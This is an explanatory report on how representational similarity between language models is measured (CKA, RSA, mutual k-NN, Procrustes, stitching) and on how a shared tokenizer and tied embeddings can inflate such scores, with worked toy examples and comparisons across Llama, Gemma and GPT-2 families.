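# Shared tokenizers and embedding geometry as confounds in measuring representational similarity between language models

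## What does it mean for two language models to have similar representations?

Representational similarity is the degree to which two neural networks organise the same inputs in the same way internally. For language models, researchers usually express it as a single score. They run the same texts through both models, record the internal vectors each model computes, and measure how well the two sets of vectors agree. They often treat a high score as evidence that separately trained models have arrived at a common way of encoding language. That inference is risky when the models had something in common before training. Many models share a tokenizer, the procedure that cuts text into units before a model processes it, and two such models can look alike in their first layers for reasons that have little to do with what either of them computes.

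### From a sentence to a prediction

A language model operates on numbers rather than letters, so a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a set vocabulary and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. One tokenizer might cut "The river froze overnight." into "The", "river", "froze", "over", "night" and the full stop, while another might keep "overnight" whole. Developers choose the tokenizer before training, and training does not change it.

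Each number then picks out one row of a table of learned vectors. That row is the token's input embedding, and the count of numbers in it is the model's width. At this point, which researchers count as layer 0, the vector for "river" is the same in every sentence. Context enters afterwards. Each layer computes an update for every position in the text and adds it to the vector already there:

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + u^{(\ell)}$$

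Here $h^{(0)}$ is the input embedding and $u^{(\ell)}$ is the update from layer $\ell$. Each update combines the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, with that of a small feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the hidden state. Because each layer only adds to the stream, the input embedding remains in the sum at every layer, although later updates can outweigh it or cancel it.

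After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. Some models use the same matrix for the input embedding and the unembedding, which is known as tied embeddings. "Representation" can refer to the vectors at any of these stages, so a claim that two models have similar representations is vague unless it specifies the layers.

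### Why the coordinates do not line up

We often cannot compare two language models by feeding them the same sentence and subtracting one hidden state from the other, because their hidden states differ in size. A hidden state in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B holds 4,096 numbers, while one in Google's Gemma-2-9B holds 3,584.

The test would fail even for models of equal width, because the axes are arbitrary. Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues (2023) explain in *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* that nothing in the residual stream gives its first or hundredth coordinate a special meaning. One could rotate every input embedding and every layer's updates in the same way, then undo the rotation wherever a layer or the unembedding takes its input from the stream. This would change every coordinate without changing the predictions. (This is exact only if one also accounts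 for the per-coordinate factors in the normalisation steps between layers.) There is no reason to expect two training runs that start from different random numbers to settle on the same axes. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, describe the general difficulty as deciding which properties of a representation are arbitrary, such as the order or sign of its axes, and which are fundamental.

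The usual way round is to compare relations between inputs. A researcher picks $n$ inputs, runs them through both models, and stacks the hidden states from one layer of each into two tables, $X$ with $p_1$ columns and $Y$ with $p_2$. Row $i$ of both tables belongs to the same input. Within each model the researcher then computes the similarity of every input to every other, most simply as a dot product:

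$$K = XX^\top, \qquad L = YY^\top$$

Each model's kernel matrix, $XX^\top$, has $n$ rows and $n$ columns whatever the model's width. Applying a rotation $Q$ to the representations doesn't change it, since $(XQ)(XQ)^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$. The matrix shows which inputs the model places close together and which far apart, and it can be compared directly with another model's matrix.

The method needs rows that correspond. If each row is a token position, two models with different tokenizers may produce different numbers of rows for the same text. Researchers therefore often pool each text's hidden states into one vector, either by averaging them or by keeping only the last one. This choice can greatly affect the measured similarity. When Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared language models with image models in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they averaged over tokens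 and reported that the last token alone gave no strong signal of alignment.

### The measures

A toy case helps show how the common measures differ. Suppose two models have hidden states of just two numbers, and the inputs are "cat", "cats", "dog" and "dogs". In model A, the first number is +2 for the cat words and −2 for the dog words, and the second is +1 for plurals and −1 for singulars. Model B has the same signs, but the first number is ±1 and the second is ±2. Both models encode the same information, but the difference between cat and dog is larger in model A, and the difference between singular and plural is larger in model B.

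**Centered kernel alignment (CKA)** is the most widely used score. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought it into the study of neural networks. In its linear form one first subtracts from each table its average row, then computes

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

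where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator equals the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of the entry in one centred kernel matrix times the matching entry in the other. The whole expression is thus a cosine, the cosine of the angle between the two centred kernel matrices, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) puts it. It runs from 0 to 1.

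CKA does not change under rotation, reflection, uniform scaling or, because the representations are centred, a constant shift. An invertible linear map that stretches one direction more than another does change the score. In the toy case, such a map turns model A's representations exactly into model B's, yet their CKA is 8/17, or about 0.47.

Kornblith and colleagues wanted the measure to depend on how much the data vary along each direction, for two reasons. First, if a measure ignores all invertible linear maps and the models are at least as wide as the number of inputs, every full-rank representation gets the same score. Second, gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the data vary most, and networks trained from different random starts develop similar high-variance directions, so the relative variances are informative. The drawback is that a few high-variance directions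 can dominate the score. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that unequal scaling and duplicated features can change linear CKA even between networks that align exactly by the paper's own definition.

**Debiased CKA** corrects ordinary CKA's tendency to score too high when inputs are few and hidden states are wide. Every input is similar to itself, so the diagonals of both kernel matrices hold large positive numbers, which raise the score even if the models have nothing in common. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) demonstrates this with two independent tables of random noise. One stayed at 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, and ordinary CKA rose as the other was widened from 10 columns to 250,000. The paper also cites an approximation for the score of two random tables, which reduces to $P/(P+N+1)$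 when both have width $P$ and there are $N$ inputs. Two unrelated models of width 4,096, compared on 1,000 texts, would score about 0.80 if their hidden states were pure noise. Real hidden states vary along fewer effective directions than noise does, so the inflation is usually smaller, but its size can't be determined from the score alone.

The remedy is to set the diagonal to zero and adjust the centring to match. Each off-diagonal entry $a_{ij}$ of a kernel matrix becomes

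$$\tilde a_{ij} = a_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l} a_{il} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k} a_{kj} + \frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k,l} a_{kl}$$

and the diagonal stays at zero. The rest of the calculation is the same cosine as before. Debiased CKA runs from −1 to 1 and averages near zero for unrelated data. It has the same invariances as the ordinary version. In the toy case it gives −0.04 where ordinary CKA gave 0.47, which shows how much of a score can come from the diagonal when there are only four inputs. The correction deals with self-similarity only. If two models are alike because the texts themselves share words, that likeness sits off the diagonal and survives.

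**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** comes from neuroscience. It tabulates the similarity or distance between every pair of inputs in each model, lists the entries on one side of each table's diagonal, and correlates the two lists. RSA is a family of measures, and its invariances depend on which similarity or distance measure and which correlation are used. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in their survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, that the original version, which uses Pearson correlation between vectors, is not invariant to rotation. (Pearson correlation subtracts the mean of a vector's own coordinates, and that mean changes when the axes rotate.) With Euclidean distances, RSA is invariant to rotation, shifts and uniform scaling. The method used to correlate the two lists also affects the score. In the toy case, a rank correlation of Euclidean distances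 gives 0.50, while an ordinary correlation of the same distances gives −0.16.

**Mutual k-NN** discards distances and keeps only neighbours. For each input $i$ one finds the $k$ nearest other inputs in each model, $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$, and averages the share on which the models agree:

$$m_k(X,Y) = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)\rvert$$

With cosine distance, the measure is unaffected by rotation, changes in vector length, or any distortion that leaves the neighbour sets intact. It also does not measure how far apart distant inputs are. Huh and colleagues chose it partly for that reason, since the exact similarity of an orange to Bill Gates may not be worth measuring.

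Wolfram and Schein applied mutual k-NN to 24 language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using 2,048 web texts, $k=10$ and the hidden state at each text's last token. For one article about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B agreed on seven of the ten nearest neighbours. These neighbours had no evident topic in common, but many ended with an invitation to follow somebody on Twitter. The two models have different tokenizers, so a shared vocabulary cannot explain the match, though the similar surface text might. At layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma, the neighbours were completely different from those in the earlier layers, and the models still agreed on six of ten. Wolfram and Schein found no such surface feature in this second set, though they allow that one may exist.

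**Procrustes alignment** goes back to the vectors themselves and looks for the rotation or reflection that best maps one set onto the other. What is left over is the distance:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q}\lVert XQ - Y\rVert_F = \left(\lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*\right)^{1/2}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Zero means a perfect fit. The first form requires equal widths, while the second also works for unequal ones. Procrustes alignment ignores only rotation and reflection unless one centres and rescales the tables first, which most users do. It is closely related to CKA: according to *Contravariance Theory*, a high linear CKA guarantees a good Procrustes fit once scale is free.

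**Model stitching** feeds the hidden states from the early layers of one model into the later layers of another, usually through a small trained connecting layer. If the combined model still performs its task well, the two representations are compatible where the models are joined. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) contrasts stitching with CKA, which compares the statistics of hidden states but doesn't measure how useful they are for the task.

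| Measure | What it ignores | Score in the toy case |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Shift, rotation, uniform scaling | 0.47 |
| Debiased CKA | The same, plus each input's similarity to itself | −0.04 |
| RSA, rank correlation of Euclidean distances | Shift, rotation, any change that keeps the order of distances | 0.50 |
| Mutual k-NN, $k=1$ | Everything except which input is nearest | 0 |
| Mutual k-NN, $k=2$ | Everything except which two are nearest | 1 |
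| Procrustes distance, centred and rescaled | Shift, rotation, uniform scaling | 0.63 (0 is a perfect fit, 1.41 the worst) |
| Stitching with a linear layer | Any invertible linear map | No loss |

So the same pair of models can come out as identical, unrelated or somewhere in between. The toy case is extreme, but measures also disagree about real models. Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues compared the last layers of eleven language models of about 7 billion parameters, using four measures set up to share the same invariances. The average rank correlation between the measures' results was only 0.35 on a test of commonsense reasoning and 0.65 on a programming test. The field also has no general ground truth for deciding which measure is correct, so *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) had to benchmark 24 measures on six separate tests, each with its own assumption about which models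 should count as similar.

### What researchers want from the scores

The best-known use of representational similarity is as evidence that models are converging. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that neural networks trained with different objectives, on different data and on different kinds of input are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality" in their representation spaces. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave. In the analogy, images and texts are shadows of one world, and better models recover more of that world. Huh and colleagues expect the convergence to strengthen with scale because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find a good one, and training favours simple solutions.

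Huh and colleagues' main evidence comes from comparing language models with image models. They ran 1,024 Wikipedia pictures through the image models and the pictures' captions through the language models, then computed mutual k-NN with $k=10$, keeping the score for the best-matching pair of layers. Language models that predicted text better also had higher scores with the image models. The scores reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or real difference. Under CKA, they found only a very weak trend.

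Later work disputes what converges. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected the scores for chance, and only the agreement about neighbours held up. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds relational structure beyond local neighbourhoods that also survives calibration. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is still no consensus on what the models are supposed to be converging to. For this report, the dispute matters less than the fact that the original test compared image models with language models. An image model has no text tokenizer, so shared tokens cannot have produced its agreement with a language model, but they could contribute to agreement between two language models.

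A second, practical use is to avoid laboriously rebuilding the tools that interpretability researchers use to read each new model's hidden states. One such tool is a probe, a small classifier that can detect, for example, whether a sentence is in the past tense from a hidden state. If a simple map can align two models' representations, a tool built for one might work on the other, and findings about one might hold for both.

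The third use is to detect copying. A developer who trains another company's model a little further and releases it under a new name will probably leave much of its internal geometry intact. Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues list both detecting illegal reuse and checking whether findings from a single model generalize as reasons to measure similarity, though they tested neither. Their results suggest that these aims conflict. The models they examined differed considerably, which makes it harder to apply findings from one model to another but easier to tell models apart.

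### When a shared factor is a confounder

A confounder here is a shared factor that raises a similarity score but is irrelevant to what the score is meant to measure. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed that the similarity structure of the inputs confounds both CKA and RSA. Two photographs with similar pixels will probably stay close together after one layer of almost any network, so two networks can have similar kernel matrices simply because both received the same photographs.

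Cui and colleagues tested CKA on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. They made two scrambled copies by adding different random noise to every parameter, then compared the copies' first layers on 20 images. The copies had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the original network and a version trained further on similar images. Ordinary CKA is inflated in samples this small, but the order of the two scores is still hard to reconcile with the idea that CKA measures what networks have learned. Cui and colleagues proposed using regression to subtract the input structure.

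Within a language model, two texts that share many tokens start from many of the same vectors. If two models use the same tokenizer, the pattern of which texts share which tokens is identical in both. Whether this pattern is a confounder depends on the question. It is a confounder if we are asking whether two models compute alike, because it exists before either model computes anything. It is also a confounder if we are testing the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, because a similarity that results from two developers choosing the same tokenizer is not evidence that their models discovered the same structure in the world.

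Someone who wants to move a probe from one model to another needs the models' vectors to be interchangeable, so similarity that comes from shared input structure counts. A probe that detects a particular word from an early hidden state will carry over if both models encode the word in matching ways, whether the match came from the tokenizer or from learning. Subtracting the shared structure would make the models look less compatible than they are for this purpose. Someone investigating whether a model was copied does need to discount that structure. Anyone may train a new model from scratch with a publicly released tokenizer, so a match that rests on the tokenizer alone would be misleading evidence of copying.

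## Do models with the same tokenizer learn similar embeddings?

Often, but not always. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, compared token vectors within three model families: OpenAI's GPT-2, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2. The models in a family differ in size but share a tokenizer, so a given token number stands for the same piece of text in all of them. Lee and colleagues drew the same 20,000 tokens at random for every model in a family. For each model they tabulated the cosine of the angle between every two token vectors, then took the Pearson correlation between two models' tables:

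$$r = \operatorname{corr}_{i,j}\big(\cos(e_i^A, e_j^A),\ \cos(e_i^B, e_j^B)\big)$$

Here $e_i^A$ is model A's vector for token $i$, and the correlation covers about 200 million pairs of tokens. This is RSA with single tokens as inputs. No text goes through either model, so the score depends only on the learned embedding tables.

Among GPT-2's four sizes, the correlation ranged from 0.69 (small and XL) to 0.89 (large and XL). Between Llama 3's 1B and 3B models, it was 0.94. Instruction-tuned models correlated at 0.98 or more with their base models, so instruction tuning barely changes the token vectors.

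### Where the similarity fails

All of those models have tied embeddings. Llama 3's 8B, 11B-Vision and 70B models do not, and their input embeddings look quite different from those of the smaller models. The 8B model's input embedding matrix correlates at 0.01 with the 1B model's and −0.01 with the 3B model's, while the 70B model's correlates at 0.20 and 0.17. But the unembeddings of all three larger models correlate with the matrices of the same two small models at 0.75 to 0.89. That was similar enough for Lee and colleagues to transfer steering vectors, which push a model towards some behaviour, between model sizes.

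The figure of 0.01 is less damning than it looks, because it doesn't compare like with like. The 1B model's matrix does two jobs and the 8B model's input embedding does only one. A fairer comparison is between two untied input embeddings. The 8B and 11B-Vision models score 0.94, but Meta built the vision model on top of an 8B text model. That leaves the 8B and 70B models, at 0.41, against 0.86 for their unembeddings. (Meta also pruned the 1B and 3B models from an 8B one, so common ancestry may have raised some of the other Llama figures.)

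Gemma 2 is a different kind of exception, since all its models have tied embeddings. Lee and colleagues describe the family as having low global similarity, but the low correlations all involve the 27B model. It correlates at only 0.39 with the 2B model and 0.36 with the 9B, while the 2B and 9B correlate with each other at 0.70, much like two sizes of GPT-2. Lee and colleagues did not know enough about how Google trained the models to explain this. One possible explanation, which they did not test, is that Google trained the two smaller models to imitate a larger model's predictions but trained the 27B model directly on text. A shared tokenizer is therefore not sufficient for similar embeddings, even if the embeddings are also tied.

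### Why separate training runs could agree at all

Two training runs start from unrelated random vectors, so any similarity between their embeddings must come from training. Lee and colleagues leave the cause unresolved and speculate that training data plays a large role. The explanation below fits their results, but they did not establish it.

Consider the unembedding first. Let $u_v$ be its vector for token $v$, $h_t$ the last hidden state at position $t$, $p_t(v)$ the probability the model gives to $v$ there, and $y_t$ the token that really comes next. The gradient formulas in *AF-Muon* (2026), a paper on training models with tied embeddings, give

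$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u_v} = \sum_t p_t(v)\,h_t \;-\; \sum_{t:\,y_t=v} h_t$$

Training moves $u_v$ against this gradient, towards the hidden states that precede $v$ in the text and away from those where the model gives $v$ high probability. "Tuesday" and "Thursday" follow similar contexts, so their vectors receive similar updates and end up close together. Which tokens follow which contexts depends on the text and the tokenizer, so two models trained on similar text with the same tokenizer learn from similar statistics. The models will learn different axes, but the angles between token vectors in one model may well be similar to those in the other.

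*Symmetries in language statistics shape the geometry of model representations* proves something close to this for simpler models. It observes that how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them, and proves that this kind of symmetry governs the geometry of high-dimensional word-embedding models, in which the months form a circle.

The best experimental evidence that token statistics can make embeddings similar comes from *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Gaber, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), a study of why models fail to carry facts from one language to another. The researchers gave every token in a 65,536-token vocabulary a duplicate with its own number and vector, then trained a 360-million-parameter model on English text, half of it written in the duplicates. After training, the average cosine between a token and its duplicate was 0.012,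 so the model had not placed them together. But the relations between tokens were similar in the two halves of the vocabulary. Linear CKA between the halves was 0.682 and mutual k-NN was 0.654, on a scale where 0 is the score after shuffling the tokens and 1 means identical spaces. The halves were about as similar as embeddings from separate training runs. They shared no vectors or token numbers, which is strong evidence that token statistics can produce much of the match. However, both halves used the same segmentation and the same kind of text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of the data.

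### What tying changes

The input side gets a sparser signal. If $g_t$ is the gradient that reaches the input vector at position $t$, and $i_t$ is the token there, then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_v} = \sum_{t:\,i_t=v} g_t$$

A token that doesn't occur in a batch gets no gradient from the input-side sum. On the output side, the model gives every token some probability at every position, so the loss generally updates every token vector at every step. (*AF-Muon* adds that some entries of the gradient may still be zero.) In a tied model, both sums contribute to the gradient of the same matrix.

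Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, trained a tied version of OLMo-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and found that the output side supplied about 70% of the embedding gradient during the first 1,000 steps. In an untied OLMo-1B, the average cosine between a token's vector and its random starting value had fallen to 0.56 by step 20,000 in the unembedding, but only to 0.87 in the input embedding. An input embedding that stays so close to its random start will correlate poorly with another model's. This can't be the whole explanation, since input vectors eventually move far from their starting values. By the end of training in Pythia-1B, a model from the research group EleutherAI, the average cosine was 0.21 in the unembedding and 0.32 in the input embedding.

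As expected, tied matrices resemble unembeddings more than input embeddings. After the best rotation, the tied OLMo-1B matrix had an average cosine of 0.669 with the untied model's unembedding and 0.420 with its input embedding. Lopardo and colleagues also found the Llama pattern in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, where the tied 4B model shared 71% of each token's ten nearest neighbours with the 8B model's unembedding but only 37% with its input embedding. *Representational Capacity* (2026) also reports that the distribution of similarities in tied matrices follows the unembedding pattern.

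This explanation fits Llama 3. The 1B model's input embedding is mostly an unembedding that also serves as input, so it matches the 8B model's unembedding rather than its input embedding. Lee and colleagues themselves suspected that the similarity of tied input embeddings might be an artifact of tying. The causal evidence is weaker. When Lopardo and colleagues multiplied the input-side gradients by five, the tied matrix's cosine with an untied input embedding rose from 0.216 to 0.222, and its cosine with the unembedding fell from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but they are tiny, and each condition had only one training run.

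### Do tokens keep the same neighbours?

A correlation over all pairs of tokens mostly measures unrelated pairs. *LLaCO* (2026) found that the average cosine between two tokens was 0.016 to 0.030 in the input embeddings of eight models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cosines between random vectors of 4,096 numbers average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.016. Noise of that size can easily hide small but real differences between unrelated tokens, while close neighbours remain easy to detect. Two models' embeddings could therefore correlate weakly over all pairs but still agree on which tokens are close neighbours.

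Lee and colleagues tested local agreement in two ways. The first, locally linear embedding, rebuilds each token's vector from its ten nearest neighbours $N_i$:

$$\min_{W_i}\Big\lVert e_i - \sum_{j\in N_i} W_{ij}\,e_j\Big\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{j\in N_i} W_{ij}=1$$

If "Tuesday" lay exactly midway between "Monday" and "Wednesday", it could be written as a weighted average of the two, with a weight of one half on each. Rotating, uniformly scaling or shifting the embeddings doesn't change these weights, so one can compare a token's weights in two models directly by their cosine similarity. For Llama 3's unembeddings, this similarity was high for most tokens in every pair of model sizes. Lee and colleagues report the same trend for GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3's input embeddings.

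The other measure is intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which a token's neighbourhood spreads out. Lee and colleagues applied principal component analysis to a fixed number of each token's nearest neighbours and counted the components needed to explain 95% of the variance. The count depends on the number of neighbours used, so only the differences between tokens matter. In GPT-2 medium, "police" has a dimension of 577 and neighbours such as "cops" and "Officers". The word fragment "ussed" has a dimension of 633 and neighbours that make little sense together. Random vectors placed among the token embeddings have an average dimension of 605. Lee and colleagues then correlated the dimensions of 500 tokens between models.

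| Models | Matrices compared | Correlation of cosine tables | Correlation of intrinsic dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and XL | Both tied | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3 1B and 3B | Both tied | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3 1B and 8B | Tied, and untied input | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 1B and 8B | Tied, and unembedding | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3 8B and 70B | Both untied input | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 8B and 70B | Both unembeddings | 0.86 | 0.70 |
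| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Both tied | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 27B | Both tied | 0.39 | −0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B and 27B | Both tied | 0.36 | −0.03 |

In the third row, there is almost no global agreement, but the intrinsic dimensions correlate fairly strongly (0.64), so tied and untied input embeddings do have something in common. This correlation is limited evidence of similarity, because "police" can have the same intrinsic dimension in two models but entirely different neighbours. The locally linear weights are a stricter test. Gemma 2's 27B model still differs from the others on intrinsic dimension, so noise among unrelated tokens probably doesn't explain its low global scores.

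### Tokens that training hardly touches

In the comparison of locally linear weights, some tokens scored zero, meaning that none of their ten nearest neighbours in one model were among their ten nearest in the other. Lee and colleagues suspected that these were under-trained tokens, which are in the tokenizer's vocabulary but rarely or never appear in the training text. A famous example of an under-trained token is " SolidGoldMagikarp". They reasoned that such a token keeps its random initial vector. Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal to everything, so the token's nearest neighbours are due to chance and won't be the same in another model.

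This reasoning works best for untied input embeddings, where an absent token's vector changes only through weight decay, which shrinks it towards zero, according to Land and Bartolo's *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024). In an unembedding or a tied matrix, the loss also moves the vector. The loss pulls a token's vector towards the model's hidden states only when that token comes next, so it only ever pushes an absent token's vector away from them. It pushes all such tokens in much the same direction, and *Fishing for Magikarp* uses that shared direction to find them. *MUTANT* (2025) applies the method to tied models built like Llama-3.2-1B. It adds dummy tokens that never occur in training, averages their vectors, and looks for real tokens nearby. Under-trained tokens in these matrices may still score zero, since the random initialization could determine which of the clustered vectors are closest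 to each other.

Lee and colleagues checked their suspicion against Land and Bartolo's lists and found little support for it. For Llama-3-8B, their procedure flagged 13,967 tokens, but only 924 of these were among the 2,225 that Land and Bartolo had identified. This precision of 6.6% is about four times what picking tokens at random from the vocabulary would give, so there is some connection. For GPT-2 medium, the precision was 3%, with 106 matches among 3,581 flagged tokens. Most tokens with mismatched neighbourhoods evidently need another explanation.

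Under-trained tokens can also distort the global scores. If the same few hundred unused tokens cluster together in two unembeddings, their high cosines will raise the correlation without reflecting anything about language. Gaber and colleagues guarded against this by keeping only tokens with at least 1,000 expected occurrences and by subtracting the average vector. Lee and colleagues don't report doing either.

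### Models from different families

Models in the same family share more than a tokenizer, so it helps to compare models from different developers. Lee and colleagues made one such comparison, between EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B and the Allen Institute's OLMo-7B, which share a tokenizer but were trained on different data. The correlation was 0.32. They take this as preliminary evidence that training data matters, but OLMo-7B has separate input and output embedding matrices, and they don't specify which one they used. If 0.32 describes input embeddings, it is not far below the 0.41 between Llama 3's 8B and 70B models.

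Models with different tokenizers can be compared using only the tokens their vocabularies share. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) took 17 models from seven families and computed linear CKA between their input embeddings for 7,460 first names that are single tokens in every model. The average was 0.694 within families and 0.544 between them. Llama-8B and OLMo-32B scored 0.667, and the 12B and 27B Gemma models scored 0.899. Those are Gemma 3 sizes, so Gemma 3 does not seem to share the Gemma 2 anomaly, at least for names.

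These scores are probably too high in absolute terms. Nayeem and Rafiei used ordinary CKA, on which two tables of pure noise with 7,460 rows and 4,096 columns would score about 0.35. Input embeddings that stay near their random initial values are closer to noise than most representations are.

Nearest-neighbour comparisons give firmer evidence that models can learn similar embeddings without sharing a tokenizer. Lopardo and colleagues matched 36,938 tokens between GPT-Neo-2.7B and Pythia-2.8B, both trained on the Pile. The tokens' ten nearest neighbours in GPT-Neo's tied embedding matrix and Pythia's unembedding matrix overlapped by 41%, compared with about 0.03% expected by chance.

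In *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, Goddard and Fernandes Neto (2025) replaced the vocabulary of Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, with that of Llama 3. The two vocabularies share about 71,000 tokens. For each missing token, they expressed Llama's vector as a weighted sum of up to 64 shared tokens, then applied the same weights to Mistral NeMo's vectors for those tokens. This is a practical test similar to comparing locally linear weights, except that poor weights damage the model. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 64.5% to 62.2%, compared with 59.4% when every missing token was given the average vector. The borrowed weights must therefore carry some usable information across families, though the gap is modest, and Goddard and Fernandes Neto assume rather than prove that a rotation roughly aligns the two spaces. When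 they moved Qwen 2.5's vocabulary into a 1B Llama model, where 86% of the tokens already overlapped, the method did no better on MMLU than giving the missing tokens zero vectors.

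## How does a shared tokenizer raise a similarity score?

Two models with the same tokenizer can score close to 1 at layer 0 even if their embeddings have nothing in common. CKA and related measures depend on which inputs have similar representations within each model, and at layer 0, two prompts that end in the same token have identical representations within any model. This effect of shared token identity doesn't depend on training. If the models have also learned similar embeddings, the shared embedding geometry raises the score further, but Llama 3 and Gemma 2 show that this similarity can't be assumed.

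### The token-identity kernel

Take $n$ prompts and represent each by the hidden state of its last token. At layer 0 this is simply the token's input embedding. (GPT-2 and some other older models also add a vector for the position, so there the argument is exact only for prompts of equal length.) Let $Z$ be a table with one row per prompt and one column per token in the vocabulary, with a 1 in the column of the prompt's last token and 0 elsewhere. If $E$ is the embedding matrix, the hidden states are $X = ZE$, and the kernel matrix is

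$$K = XX^\top = Z\,(EE^\top)\,Z^\top$$

$Z$ depends on the texts and the tokenizer, so it is the same for both models. Only $EE^\top$, the table of dot products between token vectors, is specific to each model.

Now suppose that the embeddings are random vectors of length 1. In high dimensions such vectors are nearly orthogonal, so $EE^\top$ is close to the identity matrix, and

$$K \approx ZZ^\top, \qquad K_{ij} \approx \begin{cases}1 & \text{if prompts } i \text{ and } j \text{ end in the same token}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

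$ZZ^\top$ is the token-identity kernel, which anyone with the tokenizer can compute without running a model. Two models with unrelated random embeddings both have approximately this kernel matrix, so their CKA approaches 1. Each model only has to use the same vector for "river" every time, even if that vector doesn't resemble the other model's.

### Six prompts

In a small example, six prompts end in the tokens a, a, b, b, c, c, and the token vectors are orthonormal (length 1 and at right angles to one another). The kernel matrix has a 1 wherever two prompts share an ending, including the diagonal, so it has 12 ones and 24 zeros. Centring subtracts 1/3 from every entry, turning the ones into 2/3 and the zeros into −1/3. The sum of squares is $12\cdot\tfrac49 + 24\cdot\tfrac19 = 8$. Any other model with this tokenizer and orthonormal embeddings has the same matrix, so CKA between the two models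 is $8/8 = 1$.

Suppose instead that the second model's tokenizer gives the last two prompts different endings, so that the six end in a, a, b, b, c, d. The sum of products of the two centred matrices is now 20/3, and the second matrix has a sum of squares of 61/9. CKA is

$$\frac{20/3}{\sqrt{8\cdot 61/9}} \approx 0.91$$

Finally, suppose the second tokenizer also groups the prompts in pairs, but none of its pairs match the first tokenizer's. For example, it might pair prompt 1 with 3, 2 with 5, and 4 with 6. The sum of products falls to 2 and CKA to $2/8 = 0.25$. Real tokenizers would hardly ever disagree this much on the same texts, because two prompts that end in the same word usually end in the same token under either tokenizer.

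For debiased CKA, the entries for matching pairs in the first matrix become 0.8 and the other off-diagonal entries become −0.2.

| Endings under the second tokenizer | CKA | Debiased CKA | Mutual k-NN, $k=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, a, b, b, c, c | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| a, a, b, b, c, d | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Three pairs, none matching the first tokenizer's | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.00 |

Debiasing lowers the bottom score from 0.25 to −0.25. It leaves the top score at 1.00 because the matches between different prompts lie off the diagonal. The bottom score is negative rather than zero because its pairings never coincide, while random pairings sometimes would. The 0.73 is an average because the prompts ending in c and d have no nearest neighbour in the second model, and a random choice would be right one time in five.

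### Adding similar embeddings

Real embeddings are not exactly orthogonal, so the entries for prompts with different endings are small but not zero. If two models have unrelated embeddings, these numbers are also unrelated, which lowers the score. If both models place "Tuesday" near "Thursday" and far from "river", the numbers are similar and raise the score.

We can combine the two effects in a rough formula. Let $s$ be the chance that two different prompts share a final token. If a share $p_t$ of the prompts ends in token $t$, then

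$$s = \sum_t p_t^2$$

Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the cosine between two different tokens, and $\rho$ the correlation of those cosines between the two models. For many prompts, vectors of length 1 and no single dominant ending,

$$\text{debiased CKA} \approx \frac{s + \rho\,\sigma^2}{s + \sigma^2}$$

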